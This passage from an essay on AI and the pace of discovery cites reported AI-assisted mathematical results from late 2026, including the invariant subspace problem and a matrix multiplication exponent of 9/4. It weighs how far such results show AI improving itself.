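Progress has sped up most clearly in mathematics, one of Chollet's examples of a field that advances steadily. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, in November 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes how an internal model found the argument and computer proof checkers confirmed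 a formal version.

This is the kind of surge that Flynn looked for in Dutch newspapers and didn't find. It is strong evidence that more capable minds can speed up discovery, at least in a field that needs no physical experiments and where computers can check results. It is much weaker evidence that the discoveries then improve the minds that make them, because a theorem about infinite-dimensional spaces doesn't improve the model that proved it.

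Another result comes closer to AI improving itself. In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explained in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2". Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers, therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, compared with about n^2.37 for the previous best method. AI systems spend most of their computing power on multiplying matrices, so a faster method could let the same chips do more AI research. However, a method that is faster for enormous matrices can be slower at the sizes that AI systems use. The proof also establishes that no method can have a lower exponent, so neither people nor AI can lower it further.
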